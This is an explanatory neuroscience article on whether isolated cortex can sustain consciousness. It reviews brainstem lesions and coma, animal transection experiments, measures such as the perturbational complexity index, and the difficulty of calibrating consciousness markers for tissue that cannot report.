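# Can isolated cortex sustain consciousness? Evidence from brainstem lesions, coma and anesthesia

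## What is isolated cortex, and how is consciousness judged in it?

The cerebral cortex is the brain's folded outer layer, a sheet of neurons a few millimetres thick. In humans, most of it is neocortex, the six-layered part that supports perception, language and planning. Isolated cortex has lost its nerve connections to the thalamus, the brainstem and the other structures beneath it, but is kept alive by blood or an artificial fluid. Surgeons create it when they treat epileptic seizures by disconnecting a diseased hemisphere and leaving it in the skull. Physiologists create it in animals by cutting the white matter under a patch of cortex. Neither kind of tissue can receive a question or produce a movement in response, so researchers must rely on recordings of its activity to judge whether it has experiences.

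*Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) defines an "island of awareness" as a stream of consciousness that no sensory input shapes and no movement can express. The term covers more than isolated cortex, since a whole brain alive outside the body could also be such an island, and it would still have a thalamus and a brainstem. If that brain were conscious, it would show that experience can go on without a body or a world to interact with. Consciousness in isolated cortex would be a stronger finding, because it would show that cortex can also sustain experience without the rest of the brain.

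Some artificial intelligence designs, such as that of the Thousand Brains Project, are modeled on the neocortex and give less attention to deeper brain structures. If living cortex cannot be conscious without those structures, there is less reason to think a working copy of cortical circuits is conscious than its similarity to human neocortex would suggest.

### The structures beneath the cortex

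The brainstem joins the spinal cord to the rest of the brain. Its parts, from the bottom up, are the medulla, the pons and the midbrain. Above it sits the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex, and from one cortical area to another. Smell signals can reach the cortex directly from the olfactory bulb. The hypothalamus lies beneath the thalamus, and the basal forebrain lies in front of the hypothalamus, on the underside of the hemispheres. The forebrain consists of the cortex, thalamus, hypothalamus, basal ganglia and basal forebrain. A cut through the midbrain isolates the forebrain as a whole, but does not isolate the cortex, which remains connected to the thalamus.

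The ascending arousal system consists of cell groups in the brainstem, hypothalamus and basal forebrain that send axons upward to keep the forebrain awake. In *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, Grady, Boes and Geerling (2022) place its most vulnerable point in the upper brainstem, in and around the pontine tegmentum, the rear part of the pons. They write that this is the only place in the nervous system where a single focal lesion can cause coma.

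The arousal signals reach the cortex by two routes. One leads to the thalamus, which excites the cortex. Magoun and colleagues proposed this route after they electrically stimulated the brainstems of cats and saw signs of arousal in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The other route bypasses the thalamus and runs through the hypothalamus and basal forebrain. It also includes axons that run directly from the brainstem to the cortex, such as those of the locus coeruleus, a small cell group in the pons that releases noradrenaline. According to Grady and colleagues, researchers have recently turned towards this second route.

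Noradrenaline is a neuromodulator, as are acetylcholine, serotonin, dopamine, histamine and others. Neuromodulators change how readily large populations of cells respond to incoming signals, whereas a relay neuron in the thalamus passes a particular signal to particular cortical cells within milliseconds. Cortex that loses all its subcortical connections loses both kinds of influence, so an experiment on such cortex cannot by itself show which loss mattered.

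### Wakefulness, awareness and the clinical states

Wakefulness is the aroused state, in which the eyes are open or can be opened. Awareness is having experiences, including dreams. A dreaming sleeper is aware without being awake, and so are some patients under ketamine, an anesthetic that can leave a person unresponsive to surgery but having vivid, sometimes terrifying experiences. Grady and colleagues nevertheless call wakefulness a prerequisite for consciousness. Part of the disagreement is verbal, since neurologists often use "consciousness" to mean wakefulness and awareness together.

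A patient in a coma is not awake and, unlike someone asleep, cannot be roused by any stimulus. A patient in a vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, sometimes has open eyes but moves only by reflex. A patient in a minimally conscious state sometimes acts purposefully, and does so reliably enough for an examiner to rule out a reflex. *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) points out that such disorders also occur in people with an intact brainstem, so a working arousal system does not guarantee awareness.

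Locked-in syndrome can look like these conditions, but the patient is fully aware. A lesion in the front part of the pons cuts the motor fibres and spares only those for blinking and vertical eye movements, which many patients use to communicate. Some patients lose even these movements, but Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think that they remain conscious.

Examiners usually distinguish the vegetative from the minimally conscious state with the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, which has 23 items on hearing, vision, movement, mouth movements, communication and arousal. In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020) gave it to each patient five times over two or three days and kept the best result. Behaviour can still mislead, because some patients who never respond outwardly change their brain activity when given a command.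 This is called cognitive motor dissociation and is the main evidence for covert awareness. Bayne and colleagues estimate that it occurs in roughly 15% of vegetative patients, but suspect the true share is higher because aware patients who cannot process the command will also fail the test.

### Grades of isolation

Cortex can lose its connections to varying degrees. Bayne and colleagues cover most of the human cases and the brains kept outside the body. Grady and colleagues describe the animals with severed brainstems or destroyed thalami.

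| What the cortex loses | Preparation or patient group that comes near it | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Motor output | Locked-in syndrome, above all in its total form | Senses, thalamus, arousal system |
| Sensory input | Acquired blindness or deafness (one sense); late multiple sclerosis or mitochondrial disease (several senses) | Thalamus, arousal system, often some movement |
| Sensory input and motor output, reversibly | Dreaming; ketamine anesthesia; severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the peripheral nerves | All connections within the brain |
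| Sensory input and motor output, permanently | Guinea-pig and pig brains on artificial circulation outside the body | Thalamus and brainstem |
| Neuromodulators from the brainstem | *Cerveau isolé*: an animal with a cut through the midbrain | Thalamus, hypothalamus, basal forebrain |
| Thalamus | "Athalamic" cats; rats with toxin lesions of nearly the whole thalamus | Brainstem arousal by the route around the thalamus |
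| All of these | A hemisphere after hemispherotomy; slabs of animal cortex; cortical slices in a dish | Blood supply, or a nutrient bath |

There is good evidence that people in the first three conditions can be conscious. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, paralysis can spread to the cranial nerves, and sensory nerves can also fail, until the patient looks brain-dead. Some who recover remember being vividly conscious, in an altered state, while completely paralysed. Losing contact with the world therefore does not abolish awareness, at least in the short term and in a brain with years of experience. This has not yet been shown in brains outside the body. Vrselja and colleagues restored circulation and cell functions in pig brains up to four hours after death, but the solution they used suppressed neural activity, and they recorded no global electrical activity.

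The effects of subcortical losses are harder to separate. A *cerveau isolé* animal has a thalamus but lacks the brainstem's influence, while an athalamic animal has the brainstem's influence but lacks a thalamus. Neither case isolates the effect of a single loss. A midbrain cut, for example, severs fast-signalling fibres as well as neuromodulatory ones, and the basal forebrain can still supply acetylcholine afterwards. Comparing these cases is still the best available way to find out which structures cortex needs for consciousness, and whether those structures are an outside cause of consciousness or part of it.

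Even cortex described as completely isolated may keep some connections. Hemispherotomy is epilepsy surgery that disconnects all or a large part of a hemisphere but leaves it in place with its blood supply. Bayne and colleagues say that a few connections through the hypothalamus and the optic chiasm may survive the surgery. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) note in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* that the olfactory bulb sometimes stays attached. Brain organoids, small structures that researchers grow from stem cells, differ in that they never had a body or an environment.

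### Slow waves, the spectral exponent and resting-state networks

*Thermodynamics of consciousness* (2026) explains that a patient may fail to respond because movement, sensation or attention has failed, so unresponsiveness does not prove unconsciousness. The signs researchers use instead of behaviour come mostly from sleep and anesthesia.

In deep non-REM sleep, the EEG shows slow waves, large oscillations of about one per second or less. During these waves, cortical neurons alternate between firing (up-states) and silence (down-states, or OFF-periods). The silences interrupt activity that would otherwise pass back and forth between cortical areas, which is the proposed reason slow waves accompany loss of consciousness. Sleep studies support this link, finding that people woken from non-REM sleep are less likely to report a dream if their EEG had more low-frequency and less high-frequency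 power.

Slow waves in the EEG make awareness less likely but do not rule it out. In three studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, sleepers woken from non-REM sleep reported no experience on only 22 to 50% of occasions. On the others, they recalled a dream or had a vague sense of one. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow oscillations.

The spectral exponent condenses the balance between slow and fast activity into one number. EEG power generally falls as frequency rises, roughly according to

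P(f) ∝ f^β, or equivalently log P(f) = β log f + constant,

where P is power, f is frequency and β is the spectral exponent. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope β. If β is −1, power halves each time the frequency doubles; if β is −3, it drops to an eighth. Steeper, more negative slopes usually accompany unconsciousness. To find β, Colombo and colleagues averaged the power spectra of overlapping three-second stretches of EEG, discarded the peaks that regular rhythms produce, and fitted a line between 0.5 and 20 Hz. They stopped at 20 Hz because muscle activity contaminates higher frequencies in children.

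In damaged brains, the slope of the power spectrum, measured by the spectral exponent, has an advantage over raw power. A shrunken piece of cortex may produce weaker waves at every frequency, which lowers the whole spectrum but affects its slope less. The exponent also correctly indicates consciousness in some cases where behaviour is misleading, including ketamine dreams and locked-in syndrome. In ten children who had undergone hemispherotomy, the exponent in the disconnected cortex had values typical of deep sleep.

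Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygenation, an indirect sign of neural activity. In a resting-state scan the person does nothing for several minutes, and researchers look for regions whose signals rise and fall together. The best-known group of such regions is the default-mode network, which is more active when people remember, anticipate or daydream. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) correlated the signal at one point of this network, in the precuneus on the inner surface of the hemisphere, with the signal everywhere else.

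They regard the default-mode network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, since Colombo and colleagues note that resting-state networks can persist in coma, general anesthesia and deep sleep. The claim that it is necessary is less certain, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while experience remains vivid. A preserved default-mode network in isolated cortex is therefore weak evidence of awareness.

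### The perturbational complexity index

Researchers measure the perturbational complexity index (PCI) by disturbing the cortex and recording how varied and widespread the response is, whereas they observe slow waves and resting-state networks without disturbing the brain. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, 2013) derives PCI from the idea that every conscious experience is both unified and specific. If so, the activity of a conscious brain should be integrated (many areas affect one another) and differentiated (those areas respond in different ways).

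1. A coil against the head delivers a magnetic pulse, which induces an electric field in a small area of cortex and makes neurons there fire. The operator repeats this many times, so that averaging can remove background noise.
2. About 60 scalp electrodes record the response over the first 300 milliseconds. A computer model estimates where in the cortex the signals arose, and a statistical test marks each location at each moment as active (1) or inactive (0). The result is a grid of ones and zeros, with locations down one side and time along the other.
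3. A compression algorithm of the Lempel–Ziv type, related to those behind zip files, counts the distinct patterns in the grid. Repetitive grids contain few of them.
4. Normalisation corrects for the sheer amount of activity, since a nearly empty grid compresses well only because little happened.

If the grid has L cells and c distinct patterns, and a fraction p of its cells are ones, then

PCI = c · log₂L / (L · H), with H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

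H is the entropy of the grid, or how much variety its proportion of ones allows. PCI is close to 0 for a highly repetitive grid and close to 1 for a random one.

One volunteer's results show why both properties matter. When this person was awake, a pulse of 90 volts per metre gave a PCI of 0.51. In non-REM sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21. A pulse of 160 volts per metre activated much of the sleeping cortex, but the PCI rose only to 0.23 because the active areas all responded in much the same way. Casali and colleagues found values from 0.44 to 0.67 across 32 healthy people who were awake, and values from 0.12 to 0.31 in sleep and under three anesthetics.

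Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, used this gap to set a cutoff. Their benchmark group was 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could all report whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions were wakefulness, dreaming and ketamine anesthesia, and the unconscious conditions were non-REM sleep and anesthesia with propofol, midazolam or xenon. The researchers compared possible thresholds by counting the conscious cases above each one and the unconscious cases below it. A threshold of 0.31 separated the two groups without error.

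The cutoff's perfect score partly reflects fit, because the cutoff was set using the same data, so its performance on other data is stronger evidence. It correctly classified most minimally conscious patients, both in the original study and when Sinitsyn and colleagues applied it to a new group in Moscow. Even with a larger sample, the benchmark could be wrong about people who report nothing on waking, because they may have had an experience and forgotten it.

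Because the pulse acts on the cortex directly, PCI doesn't require working senses or muscles, which makes it attractive for isolated tissue. It does require a dense electrode cap and heavy computation. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026) describes a faster variant, PCI-ST, that uses fewer electrodes but is slightly less sensitive. In animals, researchers can replace the magnetic pulse with direct electrical stimulation. PCI is harder to use in patients after hemispherotomy because stimulating epilepsy-prone cortex carries a risk.

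### The calibration problem

Researchers set PCI's cutoff using people who could say whether they had been conscious, and they trust the other measures because those agree with what people report or do. Isolated cortex can produce neither reports nor behaviour. Even for whole brains, no established method yet measures consciousness objectively, according to *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* (2025).

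Bayne and colleagues suggest extending validation through delayed reports, in which a dreamer or a patient given ketamine is cut off from the world during the recording and describes the experience later. This helps only partly with a hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected, because it will never regain contact with the world. Every brain in the benchmark did regain contact, and every one had its thalamus and brainstem attached.

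Cecconi, Laureys and Annen (2020) pressed this difficulty in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, a letter from the Coma Science Group in Liège. Slices of occipital cortex in a dish score about 0.2 on a version of PCI adapted to slices, a value that would indicate unconsciousness in a person. Cecconi and colleagues ask whether it means the same in a slice, and compare the problem to judging body temperature. A temperature of 40°C is a sign of illness in a woman at rest but normal for a bird, so applying the human threshold would make a healthy bird seem sick. A vet can correct this mistake by measuring birds that are plainly well, but nobody can do the same for isolated cortex, because no independent sign shows which specimens are conscious.

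In their letter, Cecconi and colleagues also object to treating experience as a point on one scale. They argue that high complexity seems necessary for consciousness, but no one has shown that it is sufficient. A conscious state may also need other features, such as a first-person perspective and a sense of the present moment, which a complex network could lack.

In *From Complexity to Consciousness* (2020), Bayne, Seth and Massimini replied that a marker need not be a definition. Crying, for example, is a marker of pain, although pain does not consist in crying. They agreed that slice scores and human scores are not directly comparable, because the techniques and measurement scales differ, but they rejected the conclusion that human markers can never apply elsewhere. They argued that anyone who attributes consciousness to animals already extends markers beyond humans, and that doubts about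 silicon-based systems do not apply to disconnected cortex, because it consists of neurons. They also based their confidence in complexity on its power to explain features of experience, particularly unity and richness, and not on correlation alone.

The comparison with animals is limited because a proposed marker can at least be checked against an animal's behavior, and isolated cortex has no behavior to check. The appeal to explanation is the stronger reply because it requires no report from the tissue, but it depends on a contested theory of what consciousness is. PCI is also harder to interpret in isolated cortex. Casali and colleagues describe it as a measure of the joint response of cortex and thalamus, so a low score might reflect the loss of the thalamus's contribution, whether or not the remaining tissue had any experience.

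## Why can a small brainstem lesion cause coma?

A small stroke in the upper brainstem can put a person into a coma without damaging the cortex or the thalamus. The cortex keeps its blood supply and nearly all its connections with the rest of the forebrain. Physiologists first produced this kind of coma in cats in the 1930s, and researchers still do not know which brainstem cells normally prevent it.

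### Cuts and lesions in animals

Grady and colleagues date the experimental study of arousal from Frédéric Bremer's work on cats, published in 1935. A cut through the midbrain produced the *cerveau isolé*, in which the forebrain no longer received signals from the pons, medulla or spinal cord. These cats fell into a coma, and their EEGs developed synchronous waves like those of sleep. A cut between the brainstem and the spinal cord produced the *encéphale isolé*, in which the EEG continued to alternate between sleep and waking patterns. Both cuts separated the brain from the trunk and limbs, so neither paralysis nor loss of sensation in the body could explain the coma.

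Bremer suspected that the cortex slept after the midbrain cut because too few sensory signals reached it. After the lower cut, the cranial nerves still brought in signals from the face, ears and eyes. The midbrain cut left only sight and smell, whose nerves enter the brain above it. On this view, the brainstem served mainly as a route for sensory signals.

In 1949, Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun reported that stimulating a cat's brain anywhere in a zone from the medulla to the thalamus produced an aroused EEG. They then damaged different parts of the midbrain to find which pathway carried the effect. Lesions in the tegmentum, the core of the midbrain, abolished it, but lesions at the sides and front did not, so the main sensory tracts could not be responsible. Moruzzi and Magoun proposed a parallel pathway, which became known as the ascending reticular activating system.

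Their stimulation was crude, with 50 to 300 pulses per second for several seconds, far faster than most brainstem neurons fire. Stimulating many other places, including nerves outside the brain, also wakes an animal. The experiment therefore showed that activity in this zone can arouse the cortex, but not whether the cortex depends on that activity for arousal.

Lindsley and colleagues addressed that question by removing tissue. Cats with cuts through the upper neck or the lower pons kept a normal sleep–wake rhythm, while cats with damage at or above the junction of the pons and midbrain had the EEG of coma. Destroying only the midbrain tegmentum had the same effect, but destroying the sides and roof of the midbrain did not. The critical tissue therefore lay in the core of the brainstem, above the lower pons.

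These results left one sensory explanation open. The trigeminal nerve carries sensation from the face and enters the brainstem at the pons. Later experimenters found that cutting the brainstem just above the nerve's roots caused coma but cutting just below them did not, and they proposed that trigeminal input kept the animal awake. In 1958, Batini and colleagues tested this with a slanted cut that separated the trigeminal roots from the forebrain but left more of the tegmentum connected to the forebrain. The cats stayed awake, then became comatose after a second lesion further forward.

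Before the second lesion, Batini's cats had only sight and smell, the same two senses Bremer's comatose cats had kept. The two groups differed by a small amount of tissue in the upper pons. This is the best evidence against Bremer's explanation, although Grady and colleagues still list the loss of trigeminal input as a possible but less likely cause of coma.

Smaller lesions in the same area also caused coma. After a patient fell into a coma following an exploratory puncture, researchers in Japan pushed glass rods into the brainstems of awake cats and monkeys. The animals quickly became comatose when a rod damaged the pontine tegmentum beside the locus coeruleus, even on one side only. In 1977, Jones and colleagues destroyed the upper outer part of the pontine tegmentum in cats and produced a coma that lasted 12 to 48 hours. But the cats at first took only two or three breaths a minute, so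 disturbed breathing may have contributed to the coma.

### Coma-causing lesions in people

Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, made a similar comparison in people, using MRI scans of 47 patients with brainstem strokes, nine of whom had been in a coma. They mapped each lesion onto scans of a control brainstem, which they later sliced and examined to identify its cell groups. Of the 38 patients without coma, 29 had no damage to the tegmentum, and the other nine had only a very small area of damage on one side of it.

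Seven of the nine comatose patients had tegmental damage on both sides. Four of the nine had damage only in the pons, so midbrain damage is not necessary for coma. In the other five, the damage covered the upper pons and the midbrain. The lesions overlapped most in an area that contains the locus coeruleus, the parabrachial nucleus, several other cell groups and the white matter between them. The same area also helps regulate other bodily functions, and four of the comatose patients developed a fatally high temperature without any infection.

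Damage to the front of the pons, at the same level, can leave a patient locked in but fully conscious. The coma therefore does not result from paralysis or from damage to the pons in general. A lesion covering both the front and the rear would be harder to interpret, because the patient could not signal any remaining awareness.

*A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (Fischer, 2016) narrowed the area further by comparing 12 brainstem lesions that had caused coma with 24 that had not. The method, voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping, divides a brain scan into small cubes and tests whether damage to each cube is more common in patients with the symptom. Coma was linked to damage in one small area in the upper, outer part of the pontine tegmentum. According to *How Do You Know You Know?*, a Harvard Medical School news release on the study, 10 of the 12 coma-causing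 lesions touched this area, but only one of the 24 others did.

These counts probably overstate how well the area would predict coma in new patients, because the researchers used the same 36 lesions to find it. Two patients became comatose although their lesions missed the area, and one patient's lesion touched it without causing coma. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the volume most closely associated with coma as 2 cubic millimetres. That is the size of the region where larger strokes overlap, so it does not mean that destroying 2 cubic millimetres of tissue would be enough to cause coma.

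Fischer's team then found two cortical areas whose activity correlated with that of the coma-related area in resting-state fMRI scans of healthy people. These were the anterior insula, which is folded inside the side of the brain, and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the hemispheres. In patients with disorders of consciousness, the correlation between these two cortical areas was weaker than normal, and the reduction was larger than in other networks. The brainstem may normally keep the two areas working together, but the weaker correlation could also be an effect of unconsciousness, whatever its cause.

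In a larger study, the 2025 preprint *Neuroanatomical Basis of Coma in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Zhang, White and colleagues analysed 476 stroke patients, 52 of them comatose. They concluded that combined damage to the brainstem and thalamus was both necessary and sufficient for coma, and that information about additional damage to the cerebellum or cortex did not improve the prediction. But Parvizi and Damasio found four comatose patients with damage in the pons alone, which conflicts with the claim that thalamic damage is necessary.

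Part of the conflict may come from how Zhang and colleagues divided the brain. Their statistical models treated the brainstem as a single region, so a stroke in the front of the pons counted the same as one in the tegmentum. This would make brainstem damage alone seem less dangerous than damage to the tegmentum is. Strokes also tend to injure the midbrain and thalamus together, because branches of the same artery supply both.

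*Can Pure Thalamic Strokes Lead to Severe Impairment of Arousal?* (Jaakkola, Likitalo and colleagues, 2025) found that thalamic strokes caused lasting coma or stupor only when they extended into the brainstem, as *Thalamic Strokes That Severely Impair Arousal Extend Into the Brainstem* (Hindman, Bowren and colleagues, 2018) had reported. Four patients had this outcome, and their lesions shared a small part of the upper brainstem that none of 500 control strokes had touched. The exact location is uncertain because there were only four cases, and some of these patients had had earlier strokes.

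### Cortical injuries that cause loss of consciousness

If one small brainstem area is so important, a single area of cortex might be just as important. Snider, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem*, looked for such an area in 171 American veterans who had survived penetrating head wounds in Vietnam. Field medical records showed that 64 had not lost consciousness, 91 had lost it for less than a day and 16 for longer. CT scans taken 35 years after the injuries showed that in 151 of the men, the damage affected only the cortex and the white matter just beneath it.

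No single location predicted loss of consciousness. Larger lesions made it more likely, and so did lesions in the left hemisphere. Doctors judged consciousness by whether a man responded to spoken commands, and left-sided damage often impairs language, which may partly explain the effect of left-sided lesions.

The failure to find a critical cortical area is weak evidence that none exists. Few men had damage in the same place, and Snider and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis lacked statistical power. The sample also excluded men who had died of their injuries. The result also does not suggest that people can be conscious without a cortex, because every man in the study still had most of his.

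The researchers next applied lesion network mapping, which tests whether scattered lesions belong to a common network. They located each man's lesion in the resting-state scans of 1,000 healthy people and measured how activity there correlated with activity in the coma-related brainstem area that Fischer's team had identified. This correlation predicted loss of consciousness (p = 0.004), even after they accounted for lesion size. Unexpectedly, the correlation was negative. The lesions that caused unconsciousness tended to lie in places that are less active when the brainstem area is more active.

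Snider and colleagues suggest an explanation involving the dorsal raphe, a group of serotonin-producing cells near the coma-related area. Some regions of cortex may normally inhibit these cells. An injury to those regions would remove that inhibition, and the cells would then suppress activity throughout the cortex. If this is right, even a cortical wound can cause unconsciousness through the brainstem. The idea hasn't been tested in patients, and neuroscientists disagree about whether lesion network mapping is statistically valid and specific enough to support such conclusions.

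### Maps of the ascending pathways

Lesion studies show where damage causes coma, but not which connections it breaks. Diffusion MRI helps to identify them by tracking how water moves along nerve fibres, which lets researchers reconstruct the fibres' paths. In 2024, Edlow and colleagues published *Multimodal MRI Reveals Brainstem Connections That Sustain Wakefulness in Human Consciousness*. According to *Multimodal MRI reveals three-tiered pathological co-alterations in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (2026), they mapped the arousal pathways in detail in human brains after death. A postmortem brain can stay still in a scanner for many hours, so the images can be much sharper than those of a living patient.

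A map of intact pathways cannot show which ones wakefulness requires, so researchers also need to compare patients. In a separate study, Snider's group scanned people with severe traumatic brain injuries soon after the injury. The 2026 paper reports that the comatose patients had about a fifth fewer connections from the tegmentum to the basal forebrain, hypothalamus and thalamus. Snider and colleagues describe the same results more cautiously. They report that connections to the thalamus and hypothalamus were significantly reduced, but those to the basal forebrain did not differ from normal. They add that diffusion MRI cannot distinguish permanent damage from damage that may heal.

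In the 2026 paper, patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness also had damage higher up. Those with the most damage to a tract between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex tended to score lowest on the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised. The arousal system may therefore fail at several points between the pons and the cortex, but this correlation does not show which injury made a patient unresponsive.

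Even the most connected parts of the arousal system may not be essential. *High Resolution Postmortem MRI Discovers Developing Structural Connectivity in the Human Ascending* (2025) mapped the system's fibres in seven fetal, infant and adult brains and identified two hubs, the dorsal raphe and the ventral tegmental area, a dopamine-producing region of the midbrain. Yet in the animal experiments that Grady and colleagues review, destroying the dorsal raphe did not reduce wakefulness, and destroying the ventral tegmental area together with the neighbouring substantia nigra caused lasting insomnia.

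### The search for the responsible neurons

The coma-related part of the pons contains many kinds of closely packed neurons. In 2011, Fuller and colleagues tried to find the essential ones by injecting a toxin into the brainstems of rats. Rats with extensive damage around the parabrachial nucleus became comatose. Rats that lost the locus coeruleus, the dorsal raphe or a nearby group of acetylcholine-producing cells did not become less wakeful.

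The toxin, orexin-saporin, should enter and kill only cells with receptors for orexin, a chemical that promotes wakefulness, but in practice it is much less selective. *Brainstem Circuitry Regulating Phasic Activation of Trigeminal Motoneurons during REM Sleep* (2010) explains that these receptors occur throughout the brain and that higher doses may also kill neurons with few or no such receptors. The experiment therefore implicated a region but did not identify a cell type.

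Fuller's team also injected the toxin into the basal forebrain, one of the regions parabrachial neurons project to, and the rats became comatose after a week. Other researchers had destroyed much of the basal forebrain with different toxins or electric current, and their animals had slower EEGs but remained awake. Grady and colleagues know of no other report of coma after basal forebrain lesions, so this result needs independent confirmation.

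The evidence for the parabrachial result is also limited. Researchers who study taste and breathing have often destroyed the parabrachial nucleus on both sides without reporting coma. A more precise experiment left the cells alive but stopped them from releasing glutamate, the transmitter they use to rapidly excite other neurons. Grady and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary wakefulness as mild, while *Neural Circuitry Underlying Waking Up to Hypercapnia* (2019) reports more sleep and a slower EEG. Either way, the animals were not in a coma. Activating parabrachial neurons can keep an animal awake for hours, so these neurons do promote wakefulness, even if it can continue without them.

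In another rat model of coma, described by He and colleagues, researchers injected endothelin-1, which narrows blood vessels, to cause a small stroke among the arousal cells of the brainstem. The thalamus, basal forebrain and cortex remained intact. The result supports the link between focal brainstem damage and coma, but it does not show which neurons are essential either, because a stroke destroys every kind of cell in the area it affects.

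When researchers removed or blocked one neuromodulator system at a time, none proved indispensable. Neuromodulators had seemed a likely explanation because drugs that act on them can cause sleepiness or alertness. The following results come from the review by Grady and colleagues.

| Neuromodulator | What was missing or inhibited | Effect on wakefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Orexin | Orexin itself, in people and animals with narcolepsy | Unstable, but largely normal in total |
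| Histamine | All production, in genetically altered mice | Slightly reduced |
| Noradrenaline | All production, in genetically altered mice | Normal in one study, two hours less per day in another |
| Serotonin | Nearly all serotonin in the central nervous system, in mice | Increased at ordinary temperatures, normal at 33°C |
| Dopamine | Activity of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area or dorsal raphe | About 30% lower |
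| Acetylcholine | Cells in its two main brainstem sources | Unchanged or moderately reduced |

The serotonin result shows how easy it is to misinterpret such experiments. Mice without serotonin cannot keep themselves warm, and the cold kept them awake. They slept normally in a warm enclosure.

These mild effects may occur because many cell groups maintain wakefulness together, so the others compensate when one fails. Coma would then require damage to most of them at once, as happens when a cut severs the whole brainstem. Consistent with this idea, He and colleagues report that recovery of consciousness after severe head injury depends on which combination of arousal areas has small bleeds. But according to the 2019 review, even combined lesions of neurons that produce acetylcholine and neurons that produce monoamines (including noradrenaline, serotonin and dopamine) barely changed wakefulness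 in cats and rats. If many cell groups do maintain wakefulness together, they must include others besides these.

Grady and colleagues favour a second explanation, that a particular set of neurons in the upper pons sustains wakefulness. They note that cats lost wakefulness abruptly when experimenters moved the cut a few millimetres higher, whereas a system spread along the brainstem should have failed more gradually. The overlap of coma-causing lesions in people also suggests a compact group of cells. This explanation is still an inference from where the damage lies, because no experiment has yet caused coma by silencing one identified type of neuron.

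Differences in species and method complicate the comparison. The most precise genetic techniques work best in mice, but as of 2022 nobody had reported a focal lesion that caused coma in a mouse. Mice may recover unusually quickly, or their wakefulness may not depend on the brainstem at all. Genetic changes and toxins also tend to act slowly, giving the rest of the brain time to adjust, whereas a cut or a stroke acts at once.

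### Passing fibres and the location of experience

A lesion destroys both the cells in an area and the axons that pass through it. Coma after midbrain damage might therefore result from the loss of fibres that begin in the pons. In the posterior hypothalamus, for example, large lesions made with electric current left monkeys chronically drowsy, but a toxin that killed only the cell bodies made cats sleepy for a short time. The monkeys' lasting drowsiness probably resulted from damage to axons from elsewhere.

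The early transections partly solve this problem for the pons. A cut through the lower pons severs every fibre ascending from the medulla and spinal cord, yet the animal stays awake, so the essential fibres must begin above the cut. They most likely start in the upper pons and run through the midbrain to the forebrain, which would explain why damage to either the upper pons or the midbrain can cause coma. Jaakkola and colleagues likewise suspect that the axons ascending through the central midbrain matter more than the cells around them.

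The forebrain's need for these fibres does not prove that experience occurs in the brainstem. A person loses consciousness within seconds when the heart stops, but this does not mean that the heart has experiences. Similarly, the brainstem could just keep the forebrain in a state in which experience is possible, or it could also contribute to the experience itself. Lesions cannot show which is true, because coma would be expected in both cases.

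The brain's dependence on the damaged tissue may also be temporary. Coma that begins immediately after an injury shows that the brain depended on that tissue at the time, but some cats with midbrain cuts regained a wake-like EEG over the following month. Coma is defined as a loss of wakefulness, so the claim that comatose patients have no experiences at all is a further inference. It rests on their slowed EEGs and on their having nothing to report if they recover.

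Grady and colleagues describe an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the basal forebrain activated the EEG in comatose cats with midbrain cuts, so another source of arousal could at least partly replace the missing brainstem signals. They also report that acetylcholine could activate the EEG after a midbrain cut, but not when researchers applied it directly to cortex that had lost its incoming fibres, which suggests that it works through other parts of the forebrain.

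## Can the forebrain wake again without the brainstem?

The coma that follows a midbrain cut can be temporary. Bremer studied his cats only soon after surgery, so later researchers kept animals alive longer to find out whether the forebrain's need for the brainstem is permanent. Grady and colleagues reported that some cats regained a wake-like EEG and daily rhythms within about a month. In all of these animals, the cortex was still connected to the thalamus, hypothalamus and basal forebrain.

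### Animals kept alive after a midbrain cut

Villablanca (1962), in *Electroencephalogram in the permanently isolated forebrain of the cat*, recorded from the cortex of cats that had survived a midbrain cut. The recordings alternated between high-voltage slow waves, as in sleep, and low-voltage fast waves, as in wakefulness. Bremer's preparations, recorded soon after the cut, had shown only the sleep-like pattern.

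A later experiment on kittens followed the forebrain for longer. Researchers cut the midbrain when the kittens were 9 to 27 days old and kept them alive for up to 135 days. Until the kittens were about 40 days old, the forebrain produced the immature EEG of a normal young kitten. After that, it alternated between sleep and waking patterns like those of an intact adult cat, even though it had no nerve connection to the lower brainstem. The researchers described the results as very similar to their earlier findings in adult cats, although the younger brains seemed somewhat more adaptable.

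Smells could still reach the forebrain in these kittens, and they usually changed its EEG from the sleeping to the waking pattern. This shows that a sensory signal could arouse the forebrain, but not that the kittens experienced a smell.

The exact height of the cut determined whether the forebrain could move anything. The third cranial nerve, which constricts the pupils and controls most eye movements, starts from cells in the midbrain. When the cut passed behind these cells, they stayed connected to the forebrain, and the pupils and eyes changed along with the EEG as they normally do. A cut in front of them leaves the forebrain without control of any muscle, so the EEG is almost the only evidence of its state.

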